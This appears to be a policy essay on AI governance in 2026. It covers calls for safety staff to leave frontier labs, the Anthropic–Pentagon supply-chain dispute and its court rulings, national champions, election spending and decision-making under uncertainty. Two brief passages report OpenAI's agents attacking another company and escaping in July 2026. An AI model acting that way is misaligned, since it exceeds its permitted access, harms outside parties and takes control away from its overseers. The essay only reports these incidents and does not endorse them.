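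A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to quit. He grants that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Each company believes it must win the race because only it will use the technology morally. Bengio rejects that belief for all of them, and thinks no company or country is ready to build such AI safely.

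He also describes how he deceived himself for years so that he could keep doing work he loved. Employees with a large salary and shares in their company should take that warning seriously. Bengio has an interest too, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI, and his letter asks people to work for organisations like it. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero. If its methods ever made AI more capable as well as safer, LawZero would face the same questions that Anthropic faces now.

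The developers did not dispute most of the criticism. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan under which the company would keep building. In the plan, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down and promised stronger outside assessment. Bengio said that Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI gave speeches much like his own at the United Nations Security Council.

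They reply that if they left, or stopped alone, people who worry less would lead frontier development. This is a serious argument, and the racing model supports it under some assumptions. But every developer can make it at the same time, and they cannot all be the most careful one. It also gives employees no point at which to stop, because there will nearly always be somebody worse.

Whether someone should leave a developer depends largely on their job. If a pre-training researcher leaves and doesn't join another developer, AI advances a little more slowly, but if their developer was in front, its lead also shrinks. If a safety researcher leaves, the developer may move just as fast but less carefully. Benton limited that loss by moving from Anthropic's safety team to METR, where he hopes to show that independent checks can work. He thinks there won't be the political will to slow AI down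 while outsiders cannot see what is happening at the frontier. His move creates a smaller problem, because METR assesses his former employer and colleagues.

People who stay can also influence a company by threatening to leave. If OpenAI paused partly to keep its researchers, as some believe, then a company will listen to staff who might go. Employees have less of this influence if they would never leave, and they lose it once they have left. Those who stay for the sake of safety could therefore decide in advance what would make them resign, tell a few people they trust, and review those conditions after each new model.

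It is hard to tell how much the resignations achieved. Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment in the month Coxon left, but METR's team had already started work there on 12 August.

### Swapping the names

People who like a company tend to excuse conduct they would condemn in a rival. One check is to remove the companies' names from the evidence and decide what each fact means before restoring the names.

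| What the developer did | A supporter's reading | A critic's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened a promise because of what rivals might do | It was honest about what one company can achieve alone | It kept the promise only while that was free |
| Paused training after its agents attacked another company | It accepted a heavy cost for safety | It had no choice after such an accident |
| Kept training while its closest rival paused | Its safeguards were already good enough | It took the chance to gain ground |
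| Removed most of the key evidence from an outside report | It kept dangerous knowledge from other racers | It avoided scrutiny |
| Employed a safety leader who admits there is no plan | It lets its staff tell the truth | It is building something it cannot control |

Anthropic and OpenAI both did what the first row describes. The second row describes OpenAI, and the last three describe Anthropic. Someone who chose the critic's reading for the second row and the supporter's for the third should ask whether they would choose the same readings for those rows if Anthropic had paused and OpenAI had carried on.

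A company's history can justify judging two similar acts differently. If one developer has misled the public before, it is reasonable to trust its next statement less. But the backer should be able to name the earlier incident, and should judge the company they favour just as harshly for a similar one.

An employee or investor can also apply this test in advance. Before METR or another evaluator publishes its next report, they can write down which findings would make them stop supporting the developer they favour, then ask whether the same findings about its rival would be enough to make them reject the rival. If they would need much worse findings to drop their favourite, they are backing a company because they like it, and it may not be the most careful one.

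## May a government single out one developer?

A government that favours one developer spends public money and uses powers that no customer or investor has, so it owes reasons to citizens who would have chosen differently. Whether a reason is good depends on what the government is doing, and four quite different acts can look alike to outsiders.

### Four ways to treat one firm differently

When a government chooses a supplier, it decides what to use for its own work. The developers it doesn't choose keep their other customers.

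A government backs a national champion when it gives one firm money, contracts or lenient rules to make it stronger than its rivals, which are usually foreign.

A general rule can affect one firm more than others without naming it. In July 2026, for example, a law requiring every developer to publish a safety framework would have made Mistral and DeepSeek, which had none, produce one, but would have required nothing new of Anthropic, which already had one. Any other developer without a framework would have had the same duty as Mistral and DeepSeek.

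Punishing a company means deliberately harming it because of something it did or said. A court can properly fine a company for breaking a law. Punishment is much harder to defend when the company broke no law, or when the harm goes far beyond what the government needs to protect itself.

Officials rarely admit to punishing a company without legal grounds, so outsiders have to infer it. They can ask whether the government would have treated another firm the same way for the same conduct, and whether the measure goes further than its stated purpose requires.

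### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Department of War awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations. But they still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits, which existed only in the contract.

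In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. He said that if the company refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its limits on use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February.

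The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

The government therefore did several things to Anthropic, and they do not all belong in the same category.

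| What the government did | Closest category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Required "any lawful use" in every AI contract | General rule | It covered all AI suppliers, though officials already knew that Anthropic objected |
| Stopped buying Claude for the military | Choosing a supplier | The department may buy from whomever it likes |
| Kept Claude out of contractors' military work | Disputed | It could protect military systems, but it also costs Anthropic other customers |
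| Ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude | Punishment | It covered agencies with no military role |
| Barred contractors from any business with Anthropic | Punishment | It covered business unrelated to the military |

The last row is the clearest case, because the government's lawyers conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to issue that ban and did not try to defend it. The courts disagreed about the third row.

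### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth based the designation on two laws. The older law lets the department exclude a company from sensitive national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers a much wider range of technology purchases. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, may hear challenges to a designation under the 2018 law, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

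On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the designation under the older law was unlawful. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin took this to mean covert acts such as hiding malicious code, and she saw no such threat in a company that openly refused a contract term. She also found that the department had never explained why milder measures would not work. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic.

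On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, in case No. 26-1049. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the 2018 definition covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean skilful control, with or without a bad motive. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains a new version to refuse something. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so each court could be right about the statute it applied.

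The wording of the laws explains only part of the disagreement. The judges also drew different conclusions from the same facts. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot change or switch off a copy of Claude once the military has installed it, and that the department tests each new version before using it. Katsas replied that the department will always need new versions, and Anthropic decides how each one behaves. Both points are correct, but Katsas's applies to any developer, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind.

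The judges disagreed most sharply about motive. The American constitution forbids the government to punish a company for its speech. According to the opinion quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the department tolerated Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 and acted only when the company refused a contract term, so the refusal must have been the cause. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history, noting that the department had also tolerated the two limits for two years and had called them a security risk only after the quarrel became public.

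The timing doesn't show whether Anthropic was excluded for its speech or its refusal, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the government's position in the same statement. Neither court had a company that had refused quietly to compare it with. The burden of proof therefore mattered. Lin found that speech was a substantial motive, then required the government to prove that it would have done the same without that speech. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion, and gave more weight than Lin did to the department's judgement on national security.

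Lin also pointed out that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. They kept seeking Anthropic's help with Mythos, and Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes them defending the designation in May while working out how to adopt that model. Disagreement within the government weakens this evidence. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, found in September that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on the company. But disagreement among officials does not explain Michael's conduct. On 2 March he signed the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, and two days later he wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

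Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling. She thought the word "manipulate" should have a meaning similar to the terms listed before it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes her view that Congress had "nefarious actors" in mind. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. She did not consider the free speech argument because she had already decided that the law did not permit the designation.

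Her reading of the list seems more natural. If "manipulate" covers any control a supplier has over its own product, the harsher words before it add very little. The majority can answer that Congress wrote "adversary" into the older law and "any person" into the newer one, which suggests it wanted the newer law to reach further. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements point to a narrower purpose.

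On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-government panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

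### The argument from legitimacy

A court can decide whether a designation was lawful, but people also disagree about who ought to win such a dispute. The main argument for the government has three premises:

1. Only people who answer to voters should decide how a country uses force.
2. A supplier that limits the military use of its product takes over part of that decision.
3. The supplier answers to its owners and not to voters.

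It follows that the government should prevail when the two disagree. Hegseth made this argument when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer makes it more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the armed forces face when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Katsas raised a similar worry, the "deeply sobering prospect" of an operation failing because an AI model shut down (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

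The first premise is very hard to reject. Few people would want a company's board to decide which wars a democracy may fight. People who approve when a company refuses to go along with a policy they dislike might object if it refused one they support. A developer with strong views about immigration or climate policy could also write those views into its contracts.

The second premise is weaker. Anthropic's terms only stopped the government from doing two things with Claude, whereas a veto would have stopped it from doing them at all. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break. It accepted the lawful-use language and said its agreement also recorded limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, though Amodei dismissed its safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

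The premise would be stronger if only one company could do the work, because its refusal would stop the government, at least until the government had built a replacement. The legitimacy argument is therefore weaker while several developers have models of similar quality, and becomes stronger as AI development centralises.

Someone could also accept all three premises but question which elected officials should prevail. Congress is elected too, and it could require AI companies to serve the armed forces on the government's terms or ban the uses that Anthropic refused to support. A minister who stretches a law about sabotage to cover a contract dispute is not obviously carrying out the voters' wishes. This objection would be much weaker if Congress clearly gave the Secretary the power he claimed.

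Amodei's two reasons also deserve different answers. His point about autonomous weapons is largely technical. Manufacturers often know best where their products fail, but the department could test the products itself and decide that the risk was acceptable. His point about surveillance is political. If the law has fallen behind the technology, the proper remedy is a better law, but Congress may take years to pass one and the surveillance could start immediately. A supplier that refuses in the meantime gives legislators time to decide, provided it would accept their decision.

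Some people value a supplier's ability to refuse a government as a check on the state, especially if AI replaces soldiers who could refuse illegal orders. But a company that could withhold a vital tool from a tyrant could also withhold it from a decent government to get something it wanted.

### Declining to buy and blacklisting

Even if the legitimacy argument succeeds, it supports only the government's right to control its own operations. The department could have kept that control by cancelling the contract and buying another model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free" to choose its supplier, and Thayer, who argues the other side, accepts that a company may decline the government's business.

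Blacklisting makes it more expensive for a developer to refuse a government's demands. Suppose a developer's owners would give up as much as $500 million to keep a limit they believe in. If they stand to lose only a $200 million contract, they will refuse, and the government will buy elsewhere. But if blacklisting would also cost them $2 billion in business with other customers, they will give in. The government then has a supplier that agrees with it only out of fear, and other developers learn not to object.

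Anthropic's losses are uncertain. In April the D.C. Circuit described them as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" when it refused to suspend the designation. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, but it has an obvious reason to give a high figure.

Keeping Claude out of contractors' work is harder to classify. A department that distrusts a product has good reason to stop contractors from building it into military systems, since a model that failed there would do the same damage whoever had installed it. The majority accepted that a "clean break" was simpler than examining every use by every contractor. But the 2018 law may go further than this purpose requires. A&O Shearman warns that it could cover a contractor who only uses Anthropic's coding tool to write software for the department, which the government agreed was allowed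 under the older law. Finished software doesn't need Claude to run, so a ban on writing it with Claude protects the military much less and costs Anthropic about as much.

A narrower measure would have looked much less like a punishment. The department could have barred Claude from any system where a refusal might endanger an operation, let contractors use it for everything else, and applied the same rule to every model whose developer kept similar limits.

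### Whom the public trusts

Polls do not show that Americans want either the government or AI companies to make the final decisions about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Gallup found that year that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, a larger share than wanted the government or the companies to do it.

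Trust in the government also depends on who is running it. In another Pew survey from 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. That gap might well reverse under a Democratic president, so someone designing a power to blacklist companies should expect the other party to use it one day.

These surveys suggest that many voters would prefer an independent check on both sides of the dispute to a victory for either. But they came before the dispute and covered regulation and testing, not weapons. They also don't refute the legitimacy argument, because an elected government keeps its authority over the armed forces even when most people distrust it.

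### Backing a national champion

Governments single out developers for help as well as for harm. France favours Mistral, which former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in 2023. The state investment bank Bpifrance owns shares in Mistral, and the French armed forces have an agreement to use its models. In February 2025 President Macron urged people to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT.

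The best argument for backing Mistral is independence. A country that relies on foreign models can lose access to them overnight. This happened to Anthropic's customers outside the United States in June 2026, when an American export letter took two models offline. A domestic developer reduces that risk, so it can be worth paying for even if its models are worse.

The other argument is economic. A young company may be unable to compete until it has gained experience, and private investors may not wait that long. Economists judge government support for such a company by the Mill–Bastable test, which requires that the company eventually survive without support and that its later benefits to the country exceed what the support cost.

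Suppose a government spends €1 billion a year for three years and then receives benefits worth €0.6 billion a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the support costs €2.7 billion in today's money. Ten years of benefits would be worth €4.0 billion, but four years would be worth only €1.8 billion. The government needs a little over six years of benefits to break even. That is a long time in an industry where a model loses most of its value within months, though skilled staff and computing centres last longer.

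The usual objection is that officials are bad at picking winners. Mistral has survived and grown, but French support has not yet produced a frontier developer. Whether this counts as failure depends on the aim, because a country that wants a fallback in case it loses access to American models doesn't need the best model in the world.

A more serious problem is that a champion can influence the rules meant to restrain it. In late 2023, as the European Union finished its AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the most general models. Mistral had lobbied for lighter treatment, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and held shares in it. The final law included binding rules but exempted many open-weight models from some of them. Mistral also came last in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, so a government that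 backs its national champion may not be backing the most careful developer.

A state can also support an industry without favouring one firm. Aghion and colleagues found that subsidies to Chinese manufacturers between 1998 and 2007 raised productivity more when they went to competitive industries or were spread across many firms. For AI, a government could offer computing time to any domestic developer that met published safety standards. But a small country may not have enough money or researchers for several developers, so spreading support among them could leave it with none that lasts.

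### Secret lists of trusted partners

Favouritism is easiest to detect when the government publishes its criteria. The American framework of August 2026 makes it harder to detect, because the White House has not disclosed how anyone becomes a "trusted partner" with early access to a powerful model. Early access is valuable because it gives companies a head start. Those that received GPT-5.6 before its general release had time to find and fix flaws in their own software, and to build products with the model, while their competitors waited.

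Secret criteria can favour established companies even if every official is honest. Officials will naturally turn to firms they already know, whose staff have security clearances and whose lawyers understand government contracts. A small company with better engineers may never learn that it could have applied. Dishonest officials could also reward political allies, and outsiders could not tell the difference. The developer also helps choose partners, and it may prefer its largest customers.

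A public list of partners would show hackers where to look for a model that the developer was still withholding from everyone else, which is a good reason to keep the names secret. The government could still publish its selection criteria, report how many applicants it rejected and why, and let an inspector outside the White House see the full list.

### Developers' money in the 2026 elections

Developers also try to influence governments. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants light national rules in place of separate state laws. The first candidate it opposed was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's frontier safety law and was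 running for Congress.

On the other side, the non-profit Public First Action supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, lead it. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

Anthropic gave to one group as a company, while Brockman gave to the other with his own money. Federal law forbids companies with federal contracts from giving to super PACs, but it lets their executives give as individuals. A politician who receives help from a developer's president will probably still associate that help with the developer.

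Both groups support policies that suit their backers. Investors with stakes in many AI start-ups would gain from light rules that are the same in every state. Anthropic already publishes safety reports and admits outside evaluators, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost rivals that do neither. The donors may still be sincere, since people often believe in policies that also help them. Voters should judge each proposal by what it would do, and be equally suspicious of both groups' claims to speak for the public.

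Voters may not realise that an election campaign is about AI. A group linked to Leading the Future ran advertising that attacked Bores over the work that Palantir, his former employer, did for the immigration authorities, although one of Palantir's founders backed Leading the Future. Such advertising can defeat a supporter of AI regulation without persuading anyone that the regulation is bad.

This spending makes the power to single out a developer more dangerous. If officials can blacklist a company or admit it to a secret list of partners, every developer has a reason to help elect officials who will favour it and to fear those its rivals helped elect. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make such favours harder to deliver, so developers would have less reason to spend money seeking them.

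## Why these judgements are hard to settle in advance

Someone could follow every argument about racing, ownership, mergers and blacklists and still not know what to support, for four reasons. Whether a measure helps or harms may depend on a single fact that nobody knows yet. A new power stays in force after the officials its designers had in mind have left. A technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows its effects. And people who agree on all the facts can still want different things. Research can help with a missing fact, and an expiry date can limit how long a power lasts, but neither resolves a disagreement about what people want.

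### When one unknown reverses the answer

Most uncertainty about policy is about how large an effect will be. A lower speed limit might save 50 lives a year or 500, but hardly anyone thinks it would cause more deaths, so a cautious government can start with a small reduction. When it is unclear whether a policy would help or harm, starting small gives much less protection, because even a small step may be in the wrong direction.

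Suppose a licensing office delays a model that is very good at finding software flaws for one month, but lets a few companies use it early. If attackers have nothing as good, those companies gain a month to repair their systems. If attackers already have an equally good open-weight model, the delay mostly harms the defenders who are still waiting for access. The same rule, applied by the same officials, can therefore help or harm depending on what attackers have, which they don't publish.

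For many political powers, the decisive unknown is who will hold them. Suppose a new power to stop AI training runs is worth +10 in good hands, because officials would use it against real dangers. In bad hands it is worth −15, because they would use it to punish critics and protect their friends' companies. If the chance of good hands is *p*, the power is worth

10*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 15.

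This is positive only if *p* is above 60%. Someone who sees a 55% chance that good officials will hold the power should oppose it, even though they think that outcome is more likely than not.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. If the power lapses before bad officials can do more than a third of the damage, the loss falls from 15 to 5. The power is then worth 15*p* − 5, which is positive when *p* is above one third, so the person at 55% should now support it.

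In practice, sunset clauses often work less well. In 2001 the US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date can also reduce a law's benefit, since developers may stall until the law lapses and good staff may avoid an office that might close.

| Version of the power | Good hands | Bad hands | Good hands must be more likely than |
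|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | +10 | −15 | 60% |
| Expires on time | +10 | −5 | 33% |
| Bad officials have an even chance of renewing it | +10 | −10 | 50% |
| Expires on time, but the date weakens it | +6 | −5 | 45% |

In the last case, someone who sees more than about a 71% chance that future officials will use the power well would do better with the permanent version. People who trust future officials least therefore have the most reason to insist on an expiry date.

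### When nobody can supply the probability

The formula needs a value for *p*, and there is no obvious way to get one. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past cases to count here, because no government has ever had power over AI systems more capable than people.

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of situation in which people cannot foresee most consequences of their actions. An example of the simple kind is helping an old lady across the road. Helping her slightly changes when she and many others arrive at places, and eventually which children people conceive, one of whom might become a dictator. But walking past her could lead to a dictator in the same way. Since there is no reason to think one is more likely than the other, the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value, and the helper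 can decide on the foreseeable effects alone. The same reasoning applies to a president choosing whether to sign an AI bill on Monday or Tuesday.

A choice involves complex cluelessness when there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one option will tend to be much better, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, but they also affect the size of the population for generations. Reasonable people disagree about whether that effect is good or bad, and it could be larger than the direct benefit. The arguments on the two sides are not symmetrical, so they do not simply cancel out.

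Merging AI projects fits these conditions well. Hadshar and Davidson found its overall effect "very unclear". Backing a careful developer also fits them well, as it might lengthen a cautious leader's lead or cause dangerous systems to be built sooner.

A sceptic would tell the decision-maker to settle on a probability anyway and act on it. Greaves explores another possibility, which is that a reasonable person in this situation holds a whole set of probabilities. For the power to stop training runs, they might accept anything from 40% to 80% as a reasonable chance of good hands. The permanent power is worth −5 at 40% and +5 at 80%, so their own probabilities disagree about whether to create it. Greaves considers three rules for such cases:

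- On a liberal rule, an option is allowed unless some other option is better on every probability in the set. Creating the power and not creating it are both allowed.
- On a restrictive rule, an option is allowed only if no other option is better on any of the probabilities. Neither choice is allowed.
- On a "supervaluational" rule, there is no definite answer about whether either choice is allowed.

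She finds the last rule the most promising explanation of why these decisions feel uncomfortable. If both choices were allowed, the decision-maker would be like the donkey in the old story that starved between two equally good bales of hay. Most people in that position would pick a bale without distress.

If the sunset clause works, the power is worth +1 at 40% and +7 at 80%, so creating it is the better choice at every probability in the range and under all three rules. A better design can therefore settle a question that more evidence about officials' characters might never. This is a strong reason to work on the details of a power before arguing about whom to trust with it.

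Greaves is unsure how deep the problem goes. Governments face similar conflicting reasons when deciding whether to go to war or raise taxes for schools, as do individuals when choosing a job. Most people use their judgement and decide. Conflicting arguments about AI are therefore a poor excuse for doing nothing, though the chance of an irreversible mistake is a good reason to prefer reversible choices.

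### Powers outlast the people who hold them

Control of a government can change quickly, as it did in the United States in November 2026. After the 2024 elections, Republicans held the presidency, the Senate and the House, though their House majority was only 220 seats to 215 (Roll Call, 2024). Two years later they lost both chambers. By 2 December 2026, Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, with three undecided (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). They also took nine Senate seats from Republicans, which will give them a majority of 56 to 44 in the new Senate (Associated Press, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026).

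Past elections made part of the 2026 midterm result predictable. Good Morning America reported after the 2024 election that the president's party had lost an average of 25 House seats per midterm since the Second World War. The Senate was much harder to predict, because the president's party had held steady or gained seats there in seven of the previous 16 midterms. The Associated Press calls the Democrats' gain the largest in a midterm for nearly 70 years. Mesa (2026) writes in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* that not even the most hopeful Democrat could have foreseen the result after the defeat of 2024. Some months after that defeat, only 27% of registered voters had a favourable view of the party.

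Someone designing a power for Congress in early 2025 could have known that the House would probably change hands within two years, but not which party would control the Senate.

The change is also only partial, because President Trump's administration keeps its powers over exports, military purchasing and early access to models until January 2029, while Democrats gain control of congressional hearings and subpoenas from January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to its clients, predicts that Democrats will investigate how the Commerce Department approved chip exports, how independent the government's testing office is, and how the Department of War's relationships with developers affected its purchasing. The firm also expects questions about companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom. A hostile committee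 may therefore question developers that sought the administration's favour in 2025.

The new majorities cannot enact AI law by themselves. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if Democrats win all three undecided House seats, they will need the votes of 28 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to introduce it again.

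The break-even example can include changes of government. Suppose the power to stop training runs is worth +1 for each year under a good government and −1.5 for each year under a bad one, so that ten years of one or the other give the original +10 or −15. A legislator is certain that the present government is good and has two years left, but thinks each later government is equally likely to be good or bad. The first two years are worth +2. Each year after that is worth 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 on average, so eight more years cancel the gain. If the power lasts longer than ten years, it can be expected to do more harm than good, even if the legislator is right about the present government.

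Control of a company can change too. Employees who spend years helping a careful developer gain a lead cannot take that lead back if the board appoints a reckless chief executive. Developers can also change their conduct under the same leaders, as several did when they weakened their safety promises.

### Acting before the effects are known

In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its social effects. Once the effects are clear, so much of society depends on the technology that change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). One of Collingridge's examples is the motor car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's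 most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood traffic deaths and pollution, they had built their towns around cars.

Open-weight models are an especially hard case, because a developer can only guess what people will do with the weights until it publishes them, and after that it cannot take them back.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

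Governments also need more than knowledge to control a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, says they need technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support as well. These can arrive at different times. After OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, officials learned a great deal about the danger and some legislators became more willing to act, but Congress had still not passed a law to deal with it.

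*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that early interventions can set a technology on a path that later regulation struggles to correct. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, points to early efforts to regulate cyber activity, some of which went too far. The American computing threshold for frontier models may also prove hard to correct, since lawmakers keep copying it even though capable models can already fall below it.

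Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could easily correct once they learned more. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Many later writers cite the dilemma without engaging with his arguments, as Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. This can make it sound more hopeless than he thought it was. His advice favours a stop order that expires after 90 days over a merger of every American developer, which a later government might be unable to undo.

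Governments may still do better to create the power now than to wait. Suppose it is equally likely to end up in good or bad hands. Creating it now with a working sunset clause is worth 7.5 − 5 = 2.5. Governments could instead wait until everyone knows who will hold the power, and create it only if the hands are good. If waiting loses 2 of the 10 units of benefit, it is worth half of 8, or 4, which is better than acting now. If waiting loses 6 units, because the danger arrives in the meantime, it is worth only 2. Acting now is better whenever the delay would lose more than half the benefit. This comparison also overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes that people can learn for good who will hold a permanent power, when a later election can always change that.

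Waiting does not keep the government out of AI either. People who opposed new legislation because they wanted less state control got that control anyway through the export letter of June 2026, without the hearings and time limits that a new law might have included.

### Agreeing on the facts and disagreeing about values

Suppose two people agree that there is a 70% chance that a permanent government power will be held by good officials, and agree on exactly what bad officials would do with it. Both score the good outcome at +10. One scores the bad outcome at −15, so the power is worth +2.5 to her. The other, who grew up under a secret police, scores it at −40, so the power is worth −5 to him, and he would favour it only if the chance of good officials were above 80%. Because they differ only in how bad they consider the same outcome, no discovery about AI or officials would remove their disagreement.

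Most disputes mix facts and values, and people often present a difference in values as a difference about facts because facts sound easier to defend. Each person can help separate the two by naming a finding that would change their mind. Suppose a man opposes a new government power because he fears a secret police. If he would accept the power once officials had used a similar one honestly for ten years, he and its supporters disagree partly about how officials behave. If no record would satisfy him, they disagree about what risks to accept.

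Some choices that look technical also depend on values. Schiff, a political scientist, lists several points of disagreement in AI governance, including whether rules should be adaptive or enduring. Adaptive rules suit people who mostly fear that the law will fall behind the technology, while enduring rules suit those who mostly fear that officials will bend the law whenever it becomes inconvenient.

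### Which direction to move in

People with different values can sometimes agree on the direction of a change even if they disagree about the final goal. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) uses this idea in its "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field gives an arrow for every point, like the wind arrows on a weather map. Here each point is a political view, and its arrow shows how someone who holds that view should change it because of advanced AI.

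In the special circumstances that superintelligent AI would create, people should give a new weight to an aim such as economic equality, which depends on both those circumstances and the weight they give it now. In the simplest case, the new weight is the old one plus a fixed amount, so everyone should care somewhat more about equality than before, however much they cared to begin with.

Bostrom and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence may arrive this century, then work out what would be unusual about governing it. Everyone on Earth would bear some of the risk, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI, so on almost any view of fairness she should receive some of the benefit. Governments would also need to decide faster than they usually negotiate treaties, or else slow development down until their decisions could keep up. Bostrom and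 colleagues also want "conditional stabilization", meaning that somebody could take drastic measures in time if they were needed to prevent a catastrophe.

The same method can help decide how far governments should be involved. A frontier model can harm people who never bought it, and officials know much less about it than its developer does. Both facts are reasons to want more information and outside testing than in an ordinary industry.

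| General view of regulation | For an ordinary industry | For frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The state should do very little | No special reports | Reports of serious accidents |
| The state should watch for danger | Reports of serious accidents | Reports and outside tests |
| The state should prevent danger | Reports and outside tests | Reports, outside tests and stop orders |
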